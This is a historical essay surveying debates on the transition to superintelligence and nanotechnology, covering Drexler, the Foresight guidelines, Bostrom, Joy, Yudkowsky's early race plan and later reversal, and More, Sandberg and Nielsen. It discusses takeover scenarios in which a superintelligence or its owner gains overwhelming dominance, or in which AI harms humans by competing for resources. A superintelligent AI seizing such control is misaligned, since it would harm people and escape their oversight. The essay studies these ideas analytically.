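These measures take time, so Drexler wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead to be cautious. Otherwise they might panic, or an oppressive state might develop the technology first. He rejected a worldwide ban partly because of the competition that Vinge later emphasised, and because there was no obvious place to stop. Inspectors would also struggle to find a microscopic machine or a piece of software. He thought a balance of power was no safer, since falling behind by a single day could be fatal.

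It is difficult to keep a cautious lead and also preserve peace. Drexler knew that an opponent that feared defeat might attack while it still could, so he proposed open institutions in which the Soviet Union could take part. But he also expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage and to use it, if necessary, to stop others from catching up. Together, these passages would have given a Soviet reader little reassurance. The physicist Mark Gubrud, in a paper on the Foresight Institute's website, warned that relying on "peace through strength" put the world on course for another war. He preferred an international security system with arms control and inspection, though he admitted that it would need unprecedented cooperation.

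### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, tried to turn his safeguards into rules. He and eleven others met in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the institute published a version of the rules for open review in June 2000. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under other rules, designers should encrypt a machine's blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense, make replicators depend on broadcast instructions or artificial fuel, and keep a record of every replication.

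The guidelines were voluntary. The participants hoped that insurers would offer discounts to companies that followed them, and that developers would share the most advanced tools only with others who had agreed to them. Their model was the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed although they didn't have to. This is a good precedent for self-regulation, but it also involved stopping research. Biologists had voluntarily halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the rules came out of the discussions that followed.

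The Foresight Institute did not endorse a treaty. The participants argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. But the 0.01% can also ignore voluntary guidelines. Guidelines are better than a ban only if the law-abiding majority uses its access to the technology to build a working defence, so the argument against a ban depends on active shields.

Later versions addressed different dangers. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, explained that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, because fixed machines in a factory could do the work. The main risk then came from what the factory made, such as cheap and very powerful conventional weapons. He also accepted that attackers might reprogram a nanotechnological immune system to attack itself. Nobody has yet built the kind of machine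 the guidelines were written to restrain, so their rules for replicators remain untested.

### Bostrom on values and the order of inventions

Drexler's defences would require people to stay alert indefinitely, whereas Bostrom's 1998 comment on Vinge implied that people might have to get only one decision right. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values, and Bostrom saw no reason for its most basic values to change as it became more intelligent. Each set of values would therefore have an attractor, the state of the world with the most of whatever those values favour. If the values favoured pleasure, for instance, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange matter to produce as much pleasure as it could.

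He called this the track hypothesis. Once events enter one of these tracks, they continue to its end, so the best time to influence the future is before the first superintelligence has its values. This also answers readers of Vinge who thought the world after the Singularity was unknowable. Someone who knew the builders' values could predict roughly where events would go, even if they couldn't work out what a universe full of pleasure would look like.

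The track hypothesis assumes that a single set of values wins and that builders can give the machine the values they intend. Either assumption could be wrong. Bostrom suspected that there would not be several independent, competing superintelligences, but if there were, the result might depend on their bargains and conflicts and match nobody's ideal. In 1998 he also thought that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He gave the example of one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, and found it hard to imagine why anybody would build it. Later work on AI has made such mistakes look much easier to make. If builders cannot reliably choose the values, the choice still matters for the reason the hypothesis gives, but they have much less power over it.

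In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) recommended a policy for the years before that point. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still affect the order in which technologies arrived. His policy, differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted governments to fund vaccines, sensors and diagnostic tests, delay biological weapons, and try to have defences against nanotechnological weapons in place before many countries could make the weapons. He put superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early because it could help with other dangers.

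This improves on a choice between going ahead and stopping, because a country can fund vaccines without waiting for a treaty. But it requires people to know in advance which research is protective. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems from human judgements, partly to make the systems safer. It later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, whose success drew far more money into making AI more capable. Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether this work did more to make AI safer or to shorten the time left to prepare.

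### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy (2000) doubted that protection would come first. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, he traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but the new technologies might let a small group cause mass destruction with little more than knowledge. He rejected Drexler's active shield because it might attack the biosphere, like an autoimmune disease. Jacobstein later acknowledged much the same risk.

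Joy's alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He saw a warning in the physicists of the Second World War, who kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for building it. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him, as did the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He wanted international inspection and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work.

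Joy's strongest reason for acting is also the biggest obstacle to his remedy. If a few people with ordinary equipment can build something catastrophic, waiting for defences is risky, but those people will be very hard for inspectors to detect. A small private group would be even harder to find than the secret Soviet weapons programme.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined the call for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Max More objected in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He accused Joy of ignoring what earlier writers had worked out about these technologies, and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the developments were inevitable and that society should manage them with ethical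 guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He pointed to antivirus software, which had mostly contained computer viruses, as evidence that defences can keep up. But people can usually clean up after a computer virus that gets through, which they cannot do after a replicator that consumes living matter.

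The two sides were closer than they sounded. Kurzweil accepted the relinquishment of specific technologies, citing the Foresight guidelines' rule against machines that can copy themselves in nature. Joy took part in a discussion of the same guidelines in May 2000, a month after his essay appeared, and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Both men were willing to forbid a particular kind of machine, but they disagreed about whether people should also give up the research that would make it possible.

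### Calls to stop since 2025

The same disagreement has returned over superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike Joy's relinquishment, this ban has conditions for ending it, which makes it closer to the biologists' pause of 1974.

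In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed an international treaty under which nobody could keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Counting chips partly solves Drexler's problem of inspecting software. But better methods need fewer chips, so Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI. This brings back the most contentious part of Joy's proposal, restricting knowledge itself.

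The US government chose to pursue a lead instead. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, sets out a policy of "global technological dominance". Drexler also wanted the democracies to stay ahead, but he valued the lead because it would let them slow down at the dangerous moment, a benefit that a country loses if it uses its whole lead to go faster.

Bostrom returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since ageing and disease will eventually kill everyone now alive unless someone finds a cure. He considered only the interests of people already alive, and found that a long delay would often do them more harm than good. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before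 using it fully. Developers would learn more from a pause at that stage because they would have the actual system to study, but a rival would also gain most by refusing to stop then.

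## Yudkowsky: a fast, deliberate transition to escape a dangerous slow one

Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the transition to superintelligence, while Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be safer, and Drexler and Joy looked for ways to gain time. From 1998 to 2000, Yudkowsky argued that the slow approach to superintelligence was the stage most likely to kill everyone, so a small group should try to build a self-improving AI before the world reached that stage.

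### Horizon and Transcend

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky expected the violent Horizon stage, which might last a generation, to lead to a second stage, Transcend. The first transhumans, who might be superhuman in only one field, would eventually write a seed AI, which he thought would usually take them less than a year. In Transcend, the AI would keep improving its own code, using each gain in intelligence to improve it further. Yudkowsky thought this might take a fraction of a second.

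The stages differ in speed because they depend on different feedback loops. During Horizon, technology makes people smarter and smarter people make better technology, so every round has to wait for laboratories, surgery and training. In a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) called intelligence enhancement a "Slow Horizon". His surgical methods needed years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective, which suggests about twenty years between one enhanced generation and the next. A program that rewrites itself avoids this delay. Yudkowsky had argued in 1996 that machines doing computer research would double their own speed at ever shorter intervals. Transcend, however, depended on better software and did not have to wait for new chips.

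A seed AI can begin below human level, so an ordinary team of programmers might be able to write one without anyone becoming transhuman first. The world could then skip Horizon altogether. Yudkowsky called this a "quick-kill Singularity via AI". The first superhuman mind would arrive in a world much like that of 1998, so governments would never spend a generation holding superhuman weapons with only human judgement to guide their use.

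Yudkowsky did not think people could make Horizon itself safe. He wrote that only one species in a thousand is built to survive a long Horizon, and that humans are too competitive to be among them, though he had no evidence about other species. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) made a similar point without referring to other species. It called life as people know it "meta-unstable", meaning that it must end when humanity either destroys itself or invents better minds.

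A simple model helps to test this reasoning. Suppose that each year carries a small, constant chance *d* of destruction and *s* of superintelligence. Destruction then comes first with probability about

*d* / (*d* + *s*).

If *s* and *d* are both 1% a year, the chance of destruction is 50%. Tripling *s* reduces it to 25%, which is a reason to build AI quickly. But cutting *d* to a third has the same effect, so the instability alone doesn't favour a race over arms control. Yudkowsky also needed the premise that people can speed up AI more easily than they can reduce the danger of war, which he believed. One of his rules was not to get sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics, and Yudkowsky (2000) told a correspondent who hoped to prevent a nanowar that this was hopeless in the long run.

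### An AI project for 2010

Yudkowsky published the plan online on 1 January 2000. In his announcement to the Extropians list, he gave a target date of 2010, provided that work started soon, but in the plan he preferred 2005. These were the dates by which he thought the project had to finish to get ahead of more destructive technologies, not forecasts of when AI would arrive. He defined success as creating at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought a war that killed billions would probably count as a partial failure.

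Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted most of the work to come from outside. His model was the Web, where small teams had designed the basic protocols and people all over the world had supplied the content. Open-source volunteers would develop a core AI architecture, Aicore, whose code anyone could use and improve. Companies would adapt it to their own problems and pay for further development.

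The first important product would be a tool for programmers. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a part of the brain devoted to vision but nothing similar for source code. An AI that understood code would cut the cost of software, which would give companies a reason to invest. It would also practise rewriting programs, the skill a seed AI most needs. Yudkowsky worked out his timeline backwards from a full seed AI running on rented supercomputers. The timeline began with a new programming language, Flare, and a simple version of Aicore, followed by a compiler that could optimise itself. He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years.

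Yudkowsky was less open about the politics than about the software. Ideally, the project would have rich supporters in Silicon Valley, politicians would leave it alone, and people hostile to technology would be preoccupied with other issues. He doubted that this would last. If governments restricted AI research, he wanted the project to be able to move abroad or go underground, with anonymous contributors sending in encrypted code. Under this plan, a few people would start a transition that affected everyone, and would be prepared to evade the law to do it.

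An AI industry is also hard to reconcile with a plan for skipping Horizon. Ten years of increasingly capable AI, spreading through thousands of companies, would itself disrupt society, and governments could use the same open-source code for weapons. Yudkowsky saw the economic half of this problem, and wanted to encourage educational AI and avoid speeding up applications that might cause mass unemployment. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan had become obsolete. He now thought building a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had expected, so a private research team would build it in three stages, without open-source development. He kept the older plan in reserve in case the work proved harder.

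### Why nanotechnology seemed likely to lead to war

Yudkowsky was in a hurry mainly because of the danger from nanotechnology. In January 1999 he thought it would most probably kill people through grey goo or by provoking a nuclear war. By 2000 he considered nanowar far more likely and far more deadly than grey goo.

He argued that nuclear deterrence had worked because of features that nanoweapons would lack. In a message to the Extropians list, *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave four differences:

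- nanoweapons would be much more destructive;
- a country could develop them with less visible preparation, so its rivals would have less warning;
- they would be better for a first strike, which might leave the victim unable to retaliate;
- the attacker would gain more by using them.

Deterrence depends on each side expecting to suffer badly if it attacks. If a surprise attack can prevent retaliation, each side has reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. Like Drexler, Yudkowsky worried that a power that was falling behind might attack while it still could. He credited Gubrud's analysis with describing many of these pressures, but he concluded that somebody had to build an AI first, whereas Gubrud wanted arms control.

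Yudkowsky dismissed Drexler's active shields as unrealistic. He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but not replicators that an army had designed to defeat them. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled people talking about unassailable walls of diamond. He had answered that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had been ahead of defenders since 1945.

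In the plan, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could say little about the war itself. He found it difficult to visualise the specific descent into chaos, and he had found no account of the stages of nanotechnology's development or of what it could do at each one. He expected powerful organisations to pursue nanotechnology's military uses at full speed, keep everyone else out, and use their lead for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside these organisations tried to seize control.

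These are good reasons to expect conflict, but it is less certain that a terrible war would lead to human extinction. In the comments on *Raised in Technophilia*, a reader pointed out that if one side has an overwhelming first strike, at least the winners should survive. Yudkowsky thought it likely that most of the Earth's population would be casualties, but claimed only a "significant probability" that humanity would die out.

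In 1999, Billy Brown, another member of the list, had made a related objection about nuclear war. He thought such a war would set industry back to its pre-World War II level for a couple of decades, but that people would still reach a Singularity afterward. Yudkowsky found this reassuring but doubted that the second attempt would go any better. He guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, and that a frightened public would turn against harmless ways of enhancing intelligence more than against destructive nanotechnology.

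### A deadline from "Current Rate No Singularity" dates

Yudkowsky estimated how much time was left by giving each technology a "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) date. This is when he would expect the technology to arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies came first. The date for AI, for instance, assumes that programmers have no nanocomputers.

| Technology | CRNS date |
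|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Contributions from people with brains altered in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started from Drexler's prediction, in a 1995 article in *Wired*, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, with a midpoint of 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier.

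Yudkowsky expected AI, at current rates, to arrive ten years after nanotechnology, so its supporters had to bring it forward by at least ten years. He thought they could, because AI is easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He ruled out uploading because it would have to gain thirty years and was much harder to speed up. He warned that people who trusted an uploaded human more than an AI would only make nanowar more likely if they tried to sabotage AI projects.

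The midpoint is a poor deadline, though, because if there was an even chance of nanotechnology by 2010, a seed AI finished that year had only an even chance of being first. Finishing in 2005 would have been considerably safer. If the 35% probability outside his earlier range is split equally between early and late dates, nanotechnology had a 17.5% chance of arriving before 2007, so a seed AI finished in 2005 would have had a better than 80% chance of being first.

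CRNS dates also ignore how one technology speeds up another. This matters when people act on the dates, though not when they only use them to measure how far off a technology is. Better programming tools would help people write nanotechnology design software, so Yudkowsky's AI industry might have brought his deadline closer. He called the numbers his best guesses and did not explain where most of them came from. Both 2005 and 2010 passed without either technology.

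### If nanotechnology came first

Elsewhere in the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005. He described meeting it as possible but "damned tenuous", so he also prepared in case he lost the race.

His first priority was to keep some humans alive, most likely in a survival station in space. The station would have to support life indefinitely, let its population grow into a reasonably large culture, be out of the line of fire, and exist before military nanotechnology did. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because he expected the stations to launch after nanotechnology was invented and weapons to be among its first uses. To shorten the wait, he wanted engineers to apply Drexler's design-ahead to the stations. He thought that if any intelligent life survived in the Solar System, somebody would eventually write an AI.

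The fallback Yudkowsky rated most highly was a seed AI designed in advance for computers that didn't exist yet. Nanotechnology would probably produce enormously faster computers early on, and these might make up for a crude design by searching through many more possibilities. He compared this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, so he speculated that it was about a billionth as smart as Kasparov. The real figure was nearer 200 million positions a second, but the point still holds. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and he admitted that brute force might not produce human intelligence.

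In his message about preventing nanowar, Yudkowsky wrote that the computer would need at least 10¹⁷ operations a second and 10¹⁴ bytes of memory, but that succeeding by brute force would probably take 10²¹ operations a second and 10¹⁶ bytes. He described the larger machine as having a hundred times human capacity and running at a hundred times human speed, so the smaller one matches his estimate for a single brain. With 10²⁴ operations a second, he wrote, he could run an evolving population of minds.

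Yudkowsky asked his correspondent to hold off nanowar for at least a couple of years after the first nanocomputers. During that time, he wanted the machines to go to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, Moravec and himself. By 2018 the American supercomputer Summit had exceeded the smaller specification with ordinary silicon chips, so at least that much computing power did not require nanotechnology.

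If the brute-force AI failed or nobody had designed one in time, Yudkowsky proposed an emergency attempt to enhance a human brain. Tiny devices attached to individual neurons would increase its processing power. The enhanced person might then be able to write a seed AI, or find another way to rescue everyone from the consequences of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky recognized the main difficulty, which was that nanotech weapons would probably come first, because machines that work inside a living body are much more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. The people attempting the enhancement would have to design the devices in advance, rely on the goodwill of whoever controlled nanotechnology, or cut many corners on safety.

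Yudkowsky also considered what to do about a nuclear war, which he expected to set civilisation back ten to fifty years and then leave people in much the same position. He thought a store of AI research in Australia might help the survivors win the race the second time.

### A choice between two actions

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between futures "navigation". In its simplest form, navigation means multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability, adding up the results for each action, and picking the action with the highest total. He illustrated this with two actions, and the last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

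| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action one | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action two | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He did not assign values to these futures, and the best action depends on them. If a Singularity counts as 1 and everything else as 0, action one wins by 0.50 to 0.45. If nanowar counts as −1, the totals are:

- action one: 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20
- action two: 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

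Now action two is better. The preference changes when nanowar is half as bad as a Singularity is good. Someone who cares only about reaching the Singularity will accept a ten-percentage-point increase in the risk of nanowar for a five-point increase in the chance of success, but someone who thinks the two outcomes matter equally will not.

Yudkowsky thought the world could not remain forever without either a Singularity or a nanowar. If a fraction *q* of the futures with neither outcome eventually reach a Singularity and the rest end in nanowar, the total chance of a Singularity is 0.50 + 0.20*q* for action one and 0.45 + 0.35*q* for action two. Action two is better whenever *q* is greater than one third, so delay can be the right choice even if most of these futures end in nanowar.

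Yudkowsky wrote that he never did this arithmetic for real decisions, and instead compared rough quantities. He held that navigation is the wrong tool if small changes in the assumptions alter the advice. By that standard, his example supports neither action. He was confident about the race because his own estimates were much more lopsided than those in the example. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if no one intervened.

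### The risk of a badly built AI

These calculations assume that every Singularity is equally good, and Yudkowsky came close to assuming the same in the plan when he wrote that people were in no position to be picky about what kind they got. In 1998 he had thought that a superintelligence would work out the right goals for itself, so builders should not impose any. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he later listed this belief among his embarrassing errors. In January 1999 he told the list that making an AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things. Hurrying adds little risk if a bad superintelligence is almost impossible, but if one is possible, a race makes it more likely because a team in a hurry has less time to find its mistakes.

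Racing to build friendly AI might still be worthwhile. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's 2002 argument that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it without a superintelligence's help and then survive superintelligence too. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has made a similar case for an "AGI Nanny" that would look after humanity while people developed dangerous technologies.

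Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity, and *a* the chance that a carefully built superintelligence does. The chance of surviving both in turn is

(1 − *n*)(1 − *a*).

If *n* is 50% and *a* is 10%, the chance of surviving both is 45%. A hurried AI that was certain to arrive first, and could then remove the danger from nanotechnology, would be the better choice as long as its risk of disaster was below 55%. If *n* is only 5%, the chance of surviving both rises to 85.5%, and the hurried AI's risk must be below 14.5%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the case for racing relies heavily on the forecast of nanowar, and Yudkowsky had admitted that he could not describe how that war would come about.

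His argument also assumes that one project can race against nanotechnology without starting a second race in AI. Shulman (2011), who worked at the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, contrasted people's reasons for slowing and managing AI with the risk of an arms race between states. A lead in AI might bring an overwhelming military advantage. Much of what alarmed Yudkowsky about nanotechnology also applies to a seed AI, since a small team could develop it in secret and the first to succeed might gain a permanent advantage. A government that took his plan seriously might have had reason to attack the project before it finished.

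### How Yudkowsky came to reject the race

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays in 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled noticing in 1997 or 1998 that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity. He decided that he had to develop AI at full speed so that it would come before nanotechnology, but this was already his plan. He had found a new reason for the plan without reconsidering whether it was still right.

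Yudkowsky dated the real break with his earlier views to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that his 1997 proposals would have been disastrous, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. By 2001 he had accepted that builders needed to design an AI to be friendly, but he still hadn't really believed that they could fail. He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now thought he should have told himself, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

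He also turned against an argument he had once used himself, that if careful people delay, careless rivals will win. He suspected that AI researchers vividly feared losing to a competitor, while the prospect of killing everyone felt much less real to them. Being the most careful team in the field would not be enough either, because the best available project could still make a fatal mistake.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments on that essay. He argued that a small group that insisted on solving safety was taking on a harder problem than its competitors, with fewer methods available. It would probably not finish first, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that people could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and time pressure. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered more directly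 that there is no point in getting there faster without knowing that the outcome will be good. Nesov's point is a good reason not to launch an unsafe AI, but it doesn't fully answer Legg, because if the careful group finishes second, its safe design may come too late unless the others agree to wait or adopt it.

On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes an essay, last updated around 1999, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky's later accounts of his mistakes addressed his neglect of AI safety but not his overconfident forecasts. He saw similar overconfidence in Yudkowsky's recent near-certainty that misaligned AI will kill everyone. Garfinkel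 acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen unsuccessful predictions. His comparison is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but it does not refute the arguments about AI, which don't depend on nanotechnology arriving soon.

Yudkowsky kept the idea of a rapid Transcend. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, which Garfinkel quotes, he still imagined a small team going into a basement and creating an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. But he no longer trusted such a mind to turn out well, so he came to see the speed of the transition as a reason to prevent it. In 2025, he and Soares proposed a treaty to do so.

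## More, Sandberg and Kurzweil: a gradual transition through society

Yudkowsky's plan assumed that one small project could change the whole world. Max More and Anders Sandberg doubted this, because a new technology has to pass through customers, firms, laboratories and governments before it has much effect. They expected change to be fast by historical standards but fairly orderly, much as a large city gets its food every day without anyone planning the whole supply. Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion because he thought people would merge with their machines, so no separate superhuman mind would confront them.

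### More's two objections

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, More questioned the assumption that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached the human level. He also questioned the assumption that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually. Most of Vinge's audiences, by contrast, doubted that machines could equal people but accepted the jump from there to superintelligence.

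More agreed that engineers could soon make a human-level AI run faster, but like Vinge, he did not think speed alone would make it strongly superhuman. A very fast human-level mind would have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for the results of experiments. More also pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make anyone much smarter. A single AI might outpace a single person, but people can divide a problem among themselves. He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

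The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks. A scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and few scientists work on increasing intelligence. A company with one good artificial researcher could make as many copies as its computers can run and set them all to work on the same problem. The copies could also inspect and change their own code, which nobody can do with a brain. More did consider millions of fast minds working together, and expected "impressively swift improvements" but no radical break. Whether he was right depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find, as Hanson argued.

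More's second objection applies even if a superintelligence appears overnight. To change the world, it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. More gave the example of computers, which businesses used for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. Similarly, when factories adopted electricity, many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole building.

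More summed up his forecast as "a Surge, not a Singularity". In a dialogue four years later, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he described the Surge as a rapid but continuous change in which people might become posthuman in stages, some much earlier than others. He expected it no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

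The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford also argued in the 1998 symposium that people who raced ahead of everyone else would still need electricity, supplies and protection, so their physical power would depend on the people they had left behind. Vinge replied that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure. He also expected new technologies to be so much better than the old ones, and so easy to install, that businesses would have to adopt them however much they had already invested. More had allowed for something like this, so his second objection depends partly on the order of inventions. He expected physical change to take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence.

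### What one owner would need to dominate

Even a gradual transition could end with one group in control, if its lead kept growing. Sandberg considered this danger in his own comment on Vinge. He defined a dominant technology as one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else, and set four conditions for it:

- no other technology can stop it, and neither can simple methods such as hiding or infiltration;
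- the owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar;
- the owner can detect attempts to do so;
- the owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions. For four years only the United States had them, but it could not control their development worldwide. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than American intelligence expected, and the American government had been unwilling to start a war to prevent it. Sandberg expected that superintelligence and nanotechnology would not meet the conditions either, since competing groups would have done years of research and built prototypes before anyone succeeded.

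The bomb is an imperfect precedent, however, because it could not help its owner find secret laboratories or invent a better weapon. A superintelligence might do both, and so might help its owner meet Sandberg's conditions. His argument is more convincing for early AI systems, which rivals can soon match, than for a system that is already much better than people at research and espionage.

Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get ahead of everyone else in every field. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, and a difficult project needs specialists from many fields. A small group could hire the specialists it lacks, but it would then no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

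AI could greatly reduce the number of people such a group needs. A single language model already has some knowledge of hundreds of specialised subjects, and many copies can work at once, so a future company might have as many experts in its data centres as a small nation has. The company would have more trouble replacing the physical economy. Advanced chips depend on machines, chemicals and skills from a great many firms in several countries, and a company that wants to be independent still has to buy from them.

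Sandberg thought several forces would spread technology to people who were behind. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone a *yuppie-nalle*, or "yuppie's teddy bear", because few people other than the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one, and it was no longer a status symbol. Sandberg thought trade would help too, since an advanced group can gain by specialising and buying other things from a less advanced one. Knowledge spreads especially easily because the seller still has it after the sale.

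He had been less hopeful in February 1998, when Sandberg sent the Extropians list a simple mathematical model of the same process. Let *Y*ₙ be the technological level of group *n*, and let there be *N* groups. Each group's level changes at the rate

d*Y*ₙ/d*t* = *kY*ₙ + *l*(Σ*Y*ᵢ − *NmY*ₙ),

where *k* is the rate at which a group advances by its own efforts, *l* is how strongly technology spreads, and *m* is the cost of sharing it. Subtracting one group's equation from another's gives the gap between them:

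d(*Y*ᵢ − *Y*ⱼ)/d*t* = (*k* − *lmN*)(*Y*ᵢ − *Y*ⱼ).

If sharing costs nothing, *m* is zero and the gap grows at rate *k*, no matter how much the leaders share. Sandberg concluded that differences would probably widen as a singularity approached, and that tensions would rise long before anyone became truly superhuman.

More reassuringly, the same equations imply that the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Adding them together shows that the total level of technology grows faster than the gap, by *lN*. Suppose two countries start at levels 10 and 1, with *k* at 5% a year, *l* at 1% and free sharing. After fifty years they are at about 237 and 127. The gap has grown from 9 to 110, but the leader has gone from ten times as advanced as its rival to less than twice. People may resent the growing gap even as the danger of domination falls.

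This result depends on continued sharing. If the leader keeps everything secret, *l* is zero and the leader stays ten times as advanced. Sandberg thought secretly planned jumps ahead were a powerful source of instability, and he wanted the leading groups to demand openness from each other.

### Merging with machines, or living beside them

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would dominate people even if it could. In the 1998 symposium, he defined a Dominant AI as one that takes control of every area where people care about being dominant. A Limited AI might be just as intelligent but occupy a niche that people hardly use, leaving much of human life unchanged. Nielsen noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth.

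Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that superhumans might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star. He added that some "second and third rate superhumans" might unfortunately remain in human territory. They would need electricity, minerals and land, which people also need. Humans have driven many species to extinction without particularly wanting to rule them, just by using the same places. Nielsen showed that intelligence does not automatically lead to domination, but a Limited AI could still do people great harm.

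In *Metaman* (1993), Gregory Stock argued that the superhuman being already exists and that people are part of it. He thought trade and communication were joining people and machines into a global organism, just as single-celled organisms became so interdependent that they formed animals. Moravec's review, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, explains how this organism works without a ruler. Its memory is in minds, libraries and data banks, and it acts through countless market, political and technical decisions. New methods compete, and the successful ones spread throughout the organism. Vinge tied this gentle takeoff for third place in his ranking.

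Moravec accepted most of this but thought Stock had overlooked the danger of everyone depending on a single system. He took global depressions, speculative bubbles and nationwide power failures as signs that a connected world could fail in ways nobody understands. He also thought Stock greatly overstated how long people would matter to the organism, since automation was already squeezing them out of productive work. Publishers Weekly's review of *Metaman* mentions another weakness in passing, that the organism responds slowly to crises such as global warming. It would respond too late to a crisis that developed in a month, even if it might handle one that took a century.

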